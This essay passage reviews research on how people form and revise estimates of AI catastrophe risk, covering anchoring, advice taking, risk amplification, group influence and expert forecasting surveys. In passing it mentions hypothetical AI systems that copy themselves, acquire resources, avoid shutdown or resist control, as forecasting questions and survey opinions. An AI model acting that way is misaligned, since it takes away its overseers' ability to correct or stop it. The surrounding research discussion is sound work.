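The two anchors would shift the median by different amounts. If newcomers who have seen no figure would say 15% (an invented number), the 5% anchor is 10 points away and lowers the median by 5 points, to 10%. The 95% anchor is 80 points away and raises it by 40 points, to 55%. A pessimist and an optimist with the same index can therefore have very different effects on people whose initial estimates are low. This might be part of the reason newcomers so often repeat the pessimists' figures.

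All of this is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments were about AI, and the real gap could be smaller than 45 points. Jacowitz and Kahneman chose anchors that a fair number of people would have guessed unprompted, while 95% is probably well outside what most newcomers would guess. Extreme anchors pull people further, but not in proportion. In the phone game, the pull levelled off as the hints moved further apart, and the answers within each group became more scattered because some players followed a remote hint and others didn't. Nobody asks podcast listeners whether p(doom) is above or below 95%, so they may consider the number less carefully than a participant does. Participants also generally gave their estimates soon after seeing the anchor, while Lena's friend asked her a month later.

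On the other hand, people have at least some idea how tall Everest is. They know much less about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and anchors seem to have a stronger effect when people know less.

The closest precedent is probably a set of experiments that the psychologist Scott Plous published in 1989. He asked people whether the chance of nuclear war was above or below some very low or very high percentage, and then asked for their own estimate. People who had considered the high percentage gave higher estimates. So anchoring extends to the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened and that people have strong feelings about. But these people had been hearing about nuclear war for decades, and the percentage came from a survey question rather than a worried expert.

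### People who already have an estimate

Research on advice taking starts from a different position. The participant gives an estimate, sees somebody else's, and may then revise. Researchers measure the revision with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the adviser's that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

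If Lena starts at 10%, hears 95% and ends at 27%, she has moved 17 of a possible 85 points, so the weight is 0.2. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the guest, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted his figure.

Researchers who study advice taking usually complain that people move too little toward the advice they get. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, in *Advice taking in decision making* (2000), had people answer factual questions, see an adviser's answers and revise their own. People gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, which Yaniv and Kleinberger called egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know their own reasons but see only the adviser's conclusion. Participants also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Bailey, Leon and colleagues combined well over a hundred data sets in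 *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023) and found that people moved, on average, about 40% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's.

If two people are equally well informed, the sensible weight to give the other's opinion is usually 0.5, so an average of 0.4 is slightly too low. It may be much too low when the adviser is an expert. An average of 0.4 could mean that everybody moves 40% of the way towards the advice, or that 40% of people adopt it outright and the rest ignore it. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick looked at individual revisions in *Strategies for revising judgment* (2009) and found that people often picked one of the two opinions instead of combining them.

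An extreme figure can move people a long way even when they discount it. Someone who starts at 1%, hears 95% and gives the advice a weight of 0.4 ends up at 1 + 0.4 × 94, or about 39%, which is 39 times their original estimate. If they moved 40% of the way in log-odds instead, they would end up at about 17%. We can't learn from experiments with dates and distances which scale people use when they revise a probability of doom, and for small probabilities the choice of scale matters more than whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.5.

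### Estimating before or after hearing a number

In anchoring experiments, people without an estimate of their own give answers that differ by about half as much as their anchors, or a bit more. In advice-taking experiments, people who already have an estimate move about 40% of the way to the adviser's. Newcomers to AI risk almost never have an estimate before they hear somebody else's, so if these results are comparable, they would seem more exposed than people who do.

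But the two numbers aren't comparable. The anchoring index compares groups, while the weight of advice measures how far one person moves toward the advice between a first answer and a second. The questions and the sources also differed. People who have just given an answer may stay near it to avoid looking foolish. A fair comparison would give the same advice on the same questions to people who have already made an estimate and to people who haven't.

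In *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), Christina Rader, with Soll and Larrick, compared people who saw advice first with people who made their own estimate before seeing it. Those who saw the advice first were less likely to end up close to it, the opposite of what one would expect from simple anchoring. They also thought less well of the advice and were more inclined to look for other clues. This may be because people who have no answer yet treat the advice as a first attempt to improve on, while people who already have one can treat similar advice as confirmation.

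This is good evidence that having no prior estimate doesn't always make people follow advice more closely. It doesn't show that Lena was safe, because the effect appeared with representative advice, meaning a number near the middle of what people would have said on their own. Moving a few years away from a typical guess about a date is very different from moving away from 95%, since someone who starts there and adjusts down by 20 points is still at 75%. If Lena had first settled on 10%, she would at least have noticed how far the guest's figure was from anything she had thought likely. It is plausible, then, that having your own estimate helps against extreme figures in particular. This is the best argument for writing a number down first, but these experiments don't establish that it's true.

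### When moving towards a number is a mistake

Adjusting an estimate towards a number from a wheel of fortune is an error because the number is unrelated to the truth, but adjusting it towards an informed person's number may not be. If a geographer tells you that about a quarter of the UN's members are African, you have good reason to change your estimate, and an experimenter who saw only your estimates before and after couldn't distinguish this from anchoring.

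The distinction between anchoring and taking advice is blurred even in the laboratory. When a researcher asks whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, a participant may reasonably suspect that the researcher chose 2,000 for a reason. Random numbers shift estimates less than informative ones do, which suggests that part of what psychologists measure as anchoring is ordinary learning. The rest can still do harm. *Anchoring effect*, a handbook chapter, describes research in which sentencing decisions moved towards a demand from someone explicitly identified as a non-expert, even though the decision-makers had no good reason to listen to that person.

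Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that some anchoring is rational. Adjusting an estimate takes time and effort, so it can make sense to stop before the estimate is as good as it could be. This argument is convincing for a question like the length of a river, but less convincing when someone is about to change careers because of the answer and has another week to think.

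We can't tell whether a newcomer has moved too far toward someone else's estimate of AI doom by checking it against the true answer, but we can test whether the order in which she hears estimates matters. Suppose one person hears Yampolskiy's 99% on Monday and a sceptic's 1% on Tuesday, and another hears them in the opposite order. Both then have the same information. If the first person's own estimate is still much higher, the difference comes from the order, which is not evidence about AI. A newcomer may reasonably give a pessimist's estimate a lot of weight, but not because she happened to hear it first.

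### An experiment with AI figures

A direct test would randomise the first AI risk figure that people see. Researchers could recruit adults who don't follow the subject and give most of them a short talk on how AI might cause human extinction by 2100, varying only the risk figure and its source. Everyone would then estimate the probability of extinction from AI by that date. The medians here are invented to show how to read the results.

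| What the group hears | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| The talk, with no number | 25% |
| The talk, then a wheel that stops at 95 | 30% |
| The talk, then a wheel that stops at 5 | 21% |
| The talk, with the speaker's estimate of 95% | 50% |
| The talk, with the speaker's estimate of 5% | 14% |

In this example, the argument alone raises the median by 13 points, which is persuasion. The two wheel groups are 9 points apart, for an index of 0.1, which can only be anchoring. The two groups that hear the speaker's estimate are 36 points apart, for an index of 0.4. Most of the speaker's influence would then come from people treating his number as information, and roughly a quarter from anchoring. This division is approximate, because people may think harder about a number when they respect its source.

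The researchers should ask half the participants for an estimate before the talk, to find out whether having one reduces the talk's influence. At the end they should show everybody the same wide range of published figures and ask again. Any remaining difference between the groups that first heard 95% and 5% would be an effect of order. They should also ask a month later, since an estimate that people abandon within a week matters much less than one that becomes their settled opinion.

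None of this would be very expensive. About 400 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a quarter of the average anchoring effect. Splitting each of the six groups by whether people estimate first would make twelve groups, or 4,800 people. Klein and colleagues recruited more people than that to answer questions about topics such as Mount Everest.

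## Experiments on groups: how estimates and fears change as people talk

Anchoring and advice-taking experiments end when a participant gives an answer, but Lena told hers to a friend, who may repeat it to his sister, leaving out some of the guest's reasons and getting others slightly wrong. Lena may also join a group that talks about AI every week. Researchers have to study groups to find out how a fear or an estimate changes over many such conversations.

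### The social amplification of risk

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed that people sometimes react strongly to dangers that experts consider minor because a perceived danger can grow as people and media pass it on. They called this social amplification. Perceived danger can also shrink, and they thought the public took smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon in homes too calmly.

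They divided the process into two stages. In the first, information spreads, and everyone who passes it on acts as an "amplification station", from the scientist who assesses the danger to journalists, campaigners and friends. Each keeps some of the message, drops some and adds an interpretation. Heavy coverage, repetition by different sources, disputes between experts, dramatic presentation and frightening associations (such as mushroom clouds for nuclear energy) can all increase alarm. A prestigious source can also make up for thin content.

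The other stage is the response, in which people use mental shortcuts to judge the danger and groups may adopt it as a cause. People may also treat an event as a sign of something worse. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident in a genetics laboratory may suggest that nobody is in control. When an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that the managers are hiding something. These reactions can have further effects. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, which hurt French producers too.

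Much of this fits AI easily, but critics have complained that the framework fits almost anything, because it can attribute a rise in concern to stations amplifying the danger and a fall to stations weakening it. Calling concern amplified also requires a baseline. Experts' assessments are the usual choice, but experts on AI disagree too widely for that, and Kasperson and colleagues themselves denied that there is a "true" risk separate from the socially determined one. They admitted that their framework was not yet a full theory and left open whether it would ever predict public reactions. A later analysis of 128 hazard events, *Social amplification of risk*, found that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks. But isolating the effect of one person talking to another requires an experiment, not a comparison of past events.

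### Passing a warning down a chain

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how information about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, passed along 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views and then talked freely with the second person, who talked with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

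Most of the information disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, and 13 reached the next conversation. Only three reached the end, all distorted. The participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Different chains ended up on different topics, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

Alarming statements lasted better than reassuring ones. In the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth conversation had about 24% as many negative sentences as the first but only 11% as many positive ones. People who thought the danger was greater tended to filter out more of the reassurance, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved about 45% of the way towards the tone of the message they received, close to the 40% found in experiments on advice.

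This doesn't show that the participants became more afraid. On the fitted line, someone who heard a message exactly as negative as their earlier opinion ended up 0.14 lower on a danger scale from 0 to 1. But hardly any participants knew about triclosan beforehand, so their earlier opinion was about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, and the ratings before and after may not be comparable.

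Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated chains of like-minded people. When everyone started out worried, a message with ten positive and ten negative statements gradually became alarming. A message that initially opposed the group's opinion could end up reinforcing it. These simulations show how small biases could add up, but the simulated people only followed rules the researchers gave them.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether this is worse for dreaded risks, meaning uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic ones. Human extinction caused by AI would qualify. Their 14 chains had eight positions each, and people wrote messages instead of talking. Seven chains discussed nuclear energy, and seven discussed food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles with a total of 21 positive and 21 negative statements.

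On average, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The negative share rose along the nuclear chains but not reliably along the others. But the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant, so the evidence that dread speeds up the process is weaker than it looks. Participants' own ratings of the danger rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the topics. Because the researchers asked the same question before and after, this is better evidence of growing fear than the triclosan experiment.

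The researchers also tested a correction. Each chain split at the sixth position, where one person saw only the previous message and another also read the four original, balanced articles. People who read the articles distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% for those who didn't, but the articles had no clear effect on tone. In the nuclear chains, both versions of the sixth message were more negative than the first message and didn't differ significantly from each other. With seven chains per topic, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in tone.

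If Lena's friend then reads a careful survey of the arguments about AI, he may correct several factual mistakes and stay just as alarmed. Nobody in these chains passed on a probability, so we can only guess how accurately people would pass on a p(doom) or any condition attached to it.

Reassurance sometimes spreads better than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants in a network game could send each other "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. Safe signals spread faster, and false reassurances outpaced true warnings. When people played repeatedly in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, true warnings spread further than false reassurances after the first round. But those players could learn from earlier disasters, which isn't possible with extinction. Frightened people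 also don't necessarily amplify a message more. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports that stress weakened amplification in a task that used articles about triclosan.

### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how people's estimates change when they see other people's numbers without the reasons and tone that accompany them in conversation. They put 144 students in groups of 12 and asked factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the condition.

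Estimates moved closer together when students saw other people's answers, but the group's average became hardly any more accurate. Students also became more confident. The range of estimates narrowed so that the true answer lay nearer its edge, and someone consulting the group would have seen close agreement around a wrong answer. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the guesses because a few huge guesses distort an ordinary average. For the murders, the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838 and the logarithmic average was 174, while the true number was 198.

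An identity called the diversity prediction theorem shows what happened to the individual students:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each person's estimate and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the true answer is 20, and two people first estimate 10 and 50, then move to 25 and 35.

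| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 10 and 50 | 25 and 35 |
| Group's average | 30 | 30 |
| Collective error | 100 | 100 |
| Diversity | 400 | 25 |
| Average individual error | 500 | 125 |

The group's average is no better, but the average individual error is a quarter of what it was. Individual error must also have fallen to some degree among Lorenz and colleagues' students, since their estimates became much less diverse and their collective error didn't rise. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* measured such an improvement directly in groups of six people estimating proportions. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 on a 100-point scale as they saw one another's answers.

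So moving towards a group's average can be a good idea for a newcomer, even if it makes the group less useful to outsiders.

### When one person is at the centre

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an experiment in which the results depended on who could see whose answers. The researchers put people in groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. In the decentralized groups, everybody had the same number of contacts and saw those contacts' average answer. In the centralized groups, everybody saw the answer of one central person. A control group revised its answers without seeing anybody else's.

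The decentralized groups' averages became more accurate because people with larger errors revised more, which shifted the average towards the people who had been closer to the truth. If everyone in a group had moved the same fraction of the way towards their contacts, the upward and downward moves would have cancelled out and the average would have stayed the same.

Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarises the other result as showing that centralized networks undermined accuracy. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) states it more precisely. A centralized group's accuracy depended on its central person's accuracy, so a central person who was right could make the group more accurate.

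In a hypothetical community of 40 people, one prominent pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 95% and the others put it at 10%. If the other 39 all listen to him and move 40% of the way toward his estimate, they go to 44%. Two more rounds take them to 64% and then 77%. If each member instead hears the average of four others, only four people hear the pessimist in the first round. Those four move to 18.5%, and the other 35 stay at 10%.

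But the even network protects people only for a while. If the pessimist never changes his estimate, and everybody else keeps moving towards their contacts' current estimates, the whole group eventually reaches 95%. Participants in the experiment revised their answers only a couple of times, while people in a real community may talk for years. If members keep giving some weight to their independent impressions, the group settles below 95%.

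None of this shows that the pessimist is wrong. If the correct probability were 80%, his influence would have improved the group's estimate. But a newcomer who counted the followers' estimates as well as the pessimist's would be double counting.

In the experiment, Becker and colleagues assigned people to network positions at random, whereas prominent figures in AI safety usually became prominent by impressing other people, some of whom could judge their work. They may therefore know more than a randomly chosen member, though they may also be better writers or more certain of themselves. AI safety also has several prominent people with different estimates, so it isn't really a network with a single centre.

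A prominent person's refusal to change his mind is also hard to interpret. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a group's estimate by using people's resistance to influence. A later paper, *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, reports in its review of related work that selecting resistant people has improved accuracy. This makes sense for factual questions, since someone who knows the answer has no reason to change it. With AI doom, we can't tell from resistance alone whether someone knows more or is just stubborn.

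Centola concluded in the university's announcement, *New findings refute groupthink, proving that wisdom of crowds can prevail* (2017), that people do better to argue for their views than to let opinion leaders dominate. This is sensible advice, but a network that no one dominates doesn't guarantee improvement. In one of the conditions run by Lorenz and colleagues, everyone could see everyone else's answers, and the group's average barely improved. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq et al., 2020) reanalysed four datasets covering 4,002 people and found that whether influence helps depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the network's structure. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which the result depended on how diverse and accurate the group was at the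 start.

### Group polarization

In these examples, people moved towards estimates that somebody already held. Discussion can also push a whole group further in the direction its members already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. If three people rate their concern about AI at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, convergence would bring them all to about 7, while polarization might bring them all to 8. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, about whom they were less enthusiastic. Discussion made them more favourable to de Gaulle and more critical of Americans.

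One explanation is that people hear new arguments. Members of a worried group know more reasons to worry than reasons not to, so most of the arguments they hear from each other are reasons to worry. The other explanation is social comparison. People want to hold the attitude their group admires at least as strongly as everybody else does, so they shift when they learn that others hold it more strongly than they had assumed. Experimenters have separated the two by showing people only arguments or only other people's positions, and either can produce a shift. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of 33 results found support for both explanations, with larger effects for arguments.

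If new arguments are responsible, the shift may be reasonable. Suppose three people start at even odds, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that favours catastrophe by 2 to 1, so each says 67%. After sharing their evidence, they should all say 89%, because the combined odds are 8 to 1. But if their evidence all came from the same book, they should stay at 67%.

There is good evidence that discussion can make attitudes more extreme, but most of the classic experiments put strangers together for a short time and measured attitudes or hypothetical choices. Mock juries are a closer comparison to p(doom), since neither damages nor p(doom) can be checked against a known answer. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied about 500 mock juries in *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000). Juries usually awarded more punitive damages than their median member had favoured beforehand.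 But when jurors rated how severe a punishment should be, discussion made low ratings lower as well as high ratings higher.

Discussion also doesn't always polarize a group. In the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a random sample of the public talks with the help of balanced briefing material and trained moderators, and opinions don't consistently become more extreme. A group that people join because AI frightens them lacks at least the random sample.

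It is hard to say which way polarization would push such a group's p(doom). An average of 30% is below the middle of the scale but far above the estimates of people who consider the risk negligible. Members might compete to sound calm if they see themselves as moderates who reject hysteria, or raise their estimates if they admire people willing to face a terrible truth.

### Would AI safety groups behave this way?

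Members of AI safety groups may have known each other for years, and they discuss a question whose answer nobody can look up. Lorenz and colleagues presumed that herding would be stronger on such questions, but they didn't test this. It is plausible because the improvement in decentralized groups depended on inaccurate people revising more than accurate ones. People guessing calories may have a rough idea of how good their guesses are, but nobody has had feedback on forecasts of human extinction, so a person's confidence in such a forecast may have little to do with its accuracy.

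Knowing each other for years could make a group's estimates better or worse. Friends can learn whose judgment is good on other questions, and they may remember who got an opinion from whom. But they may have more to lose by disagreeing than strangers in a laboratory do, and they have many more chances to influence each other. Long acquaintance should also reduce polarization caused by new arguments, since old friends have already heard most of each other's arguments, but it wouldn't reduce polarization caused by social comparison in the same way.

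Discussion can also make estimates more accurate. In a study published in 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. Unlike the students in Zurich, people in these groups could explain their answers. A safety group might get the same benefit from discussing what a current AI model can do, because members can check that. Better answers to such questions should improve the reasoning behind a p(doom), but they can't show whether the final number is right.

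Published estimates suggest that people can talk to a pessimist for years without coming to agree with him. Christiano has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, and his 2023 estimates were still far below Yudkowsky's. But people who publish their own estimates are probably more independent than most, so we can learn little from them about a group's quieter members. To study those members, researchers would have to collect private estimates from people when they join a group and again a year or two later, and compare them with estimates from similar people who never joined.

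## Surveys and forecasting tournaments: how far expert estimates differ

If Lena stopped trusting her podcast guest, she could look up what groups of experts think. Since 2016, researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists, safety specialists and skilled forecasters how likely a catastrophe is. The group medians range from about 0.1% to 25%, so she would still have to decide whom to believe, but she would learn that 95% is far above every group's median.

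### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. In 2016 it asked respondents how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be. The worst of the five outcomes listed was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later rounds also asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

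| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | Median for the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the respondents had answered 21 months earlier. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at one of six venues in 2023. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

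A minority of very worried people pulls the mean up. AI Impacts asked the question in three versions, and the 1,489 answers had a combined mean of 18.2%. About half of the answers (51%) were 10% or higher, and about a quarter (26%) were 25% or higher. The 49% of respondents who answered below 10% can have added at most 4.9 points to the mean, so the others must have averaged more than 26%. Someone who says "AI researchers put it at 18%" is quoting a number that comes mostly from the more worried half. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks.

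Medians have their own quirks, though. People answer such questions in round numbers, so when about half of them are at 10% or above, a small shift can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The doubling since 2023 is therefore less dramatic than it seems. The mean for the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. (Medians needn't even fit together. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round, the medians for the five outcomes add up to 80%.)

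Wording also changes the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways, one of which had a median of 10% while the overall figure was 5%. The higher median came from a question about people failing to control advanced AI systems and so causing extinction or disempowerment. That is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than the outcomes in general. Different people answered the different versions, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce this result. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version.

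The effect is far larger for dates. In the latest round, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart.

With a response rate of 10%, the people who answered may also be more worried than those who didn't. Readers of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 round, argued about this. If people who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to answer as everybody else, their true share would be about 26% instead of 51%. A factor of three seems high for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. Sandkühler and colleagues also found similar response rates across most of the groups they could compare, but they couldn't compare worried and unworried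 people because they didn't know the views of those who never replied. The latest sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

A researcher who answers 10% may not spend much time worrying about extinction. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended response. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Many respondents may never have put a number on extinction before the survey, which could make their answers quite easy to sway, as the effects of wording suggest.

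### Knowledge and concern

Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with several technical terms. We can't derive a p(doom) from these ratings.

The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters had some common ground, however. Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such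 risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

Respondents least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. One such idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Another is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew it thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

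Field suspects that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. If he is right, a newcomer should give less weight to a famous machine-learning researcher who dismisses the risk without having read about it. But sceptics would tend to know less about the subject even if knowledge had no effect on concern, because people who are already worried look for things to read. A sceptic who thinks the subject is science fiction has little reason to learn what scalable oversight means. People who join an AI safety group may also pick up its vocabulary and its level of worry together. For example, one of Field's terms is "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky coined for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Someone's familiarity with the term is at least as much a sign of the company they keep as of their expertise.

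The correlations can't settle this, and they are weak anyway. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The average ratings for safety researchers suggest that the group had only seven people, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field did the work.

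He also ran a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. None of the passages changed opinions much. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But people learn little about a field from a passage that takes less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

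### Four months of arguing for money

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much longer test of persuasion called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups that took part. The 80 domain experts knew about particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 89 superforecasters had unusually accurate records on short-range questions about many subjects.

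Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's written reasons. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the Institute partly rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

The median domain expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction caused by AI, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Forecasts also varied widely within the groups. One reader calculated that the middle 90% of individual forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even excluding the seven people who answered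 zero.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. This is surprising because people in the experiments on advice moved about 40% of the way to a stranger's answer on questions they hardly cared about, and here each group knew that the other had a serious claim to be better informed. But each group also had a reason not to defer. The superforecasters could say that experts on a danger tend to exaggerate it, and the experts could say that a good record of forecasting elections counts for little on questions about superintelligence.

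The experts were also not fully independent of one another. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Much of the worry about AI developed in that movement, so some of the experts' agreement may come from shared sources, in which case their median partly counts the same sources more than once. Reports that quote the tournament can also leave out the superforecasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI near 3%, but doesn't mention that the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

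### Two groups of eleven

In 2023, the Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed so much. It brought together 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), calls this an adversarial collaboration.

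The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group lowered its estimate, but by only about 8% in log-odds.

By the end, each side could describe the other's reasoning well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also didn't disagree much about the next few years. One of the best test questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

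The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about how fast the world can change and which side bears the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that extinction is extremely hard to bring about, that societies usually react to danger in time, and that a claim so far outside past experience needs very strong evidence. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than people would be dangerous by default. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would eventually lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. A newcomer who hears that a sceptic puts the risk by 2100 at 0.12% could therefore wrongly conclude that the sceptic sees little long-term danger.

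### The 2026 panel

The Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every few months. The May and June 2026 round included a question, similar to one in the 2022 tournament, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds the experts' answers when asked to assume slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

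| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In 2022, the experts' median for 2100 was more than five times the superforecasters', but in 2026 it was only twice as high. The superforecasters' median hardly moved, from 2.13% to 2.4%. The two surveys asked different experts, so the drop in the experts' median doesn't show that individual experts became less worried. The 2022 group included many people who worked on existential risk, while the 2026 panel draws more widely on computer scientists, economists, people in industry and others. The choice of experts can affect the median as much as developments in AI between the surveys.

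The superforecasters expect serious AI accidents, but think it very unlikely that one will kill hundreds of millions of people. Their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, higher than the experts' 62% and twice the public's 35%.

In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict what share of its expert panel would later say that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The Institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but the share of experts expected to choose a scenario is not the probability that it will happen. The Institute corrected the report after a critic objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

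The medians also don't show how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from the uncertainty each expert expressed about their own answer. Lena would therefore remain quite uncertain even if she knew which expert to trust.

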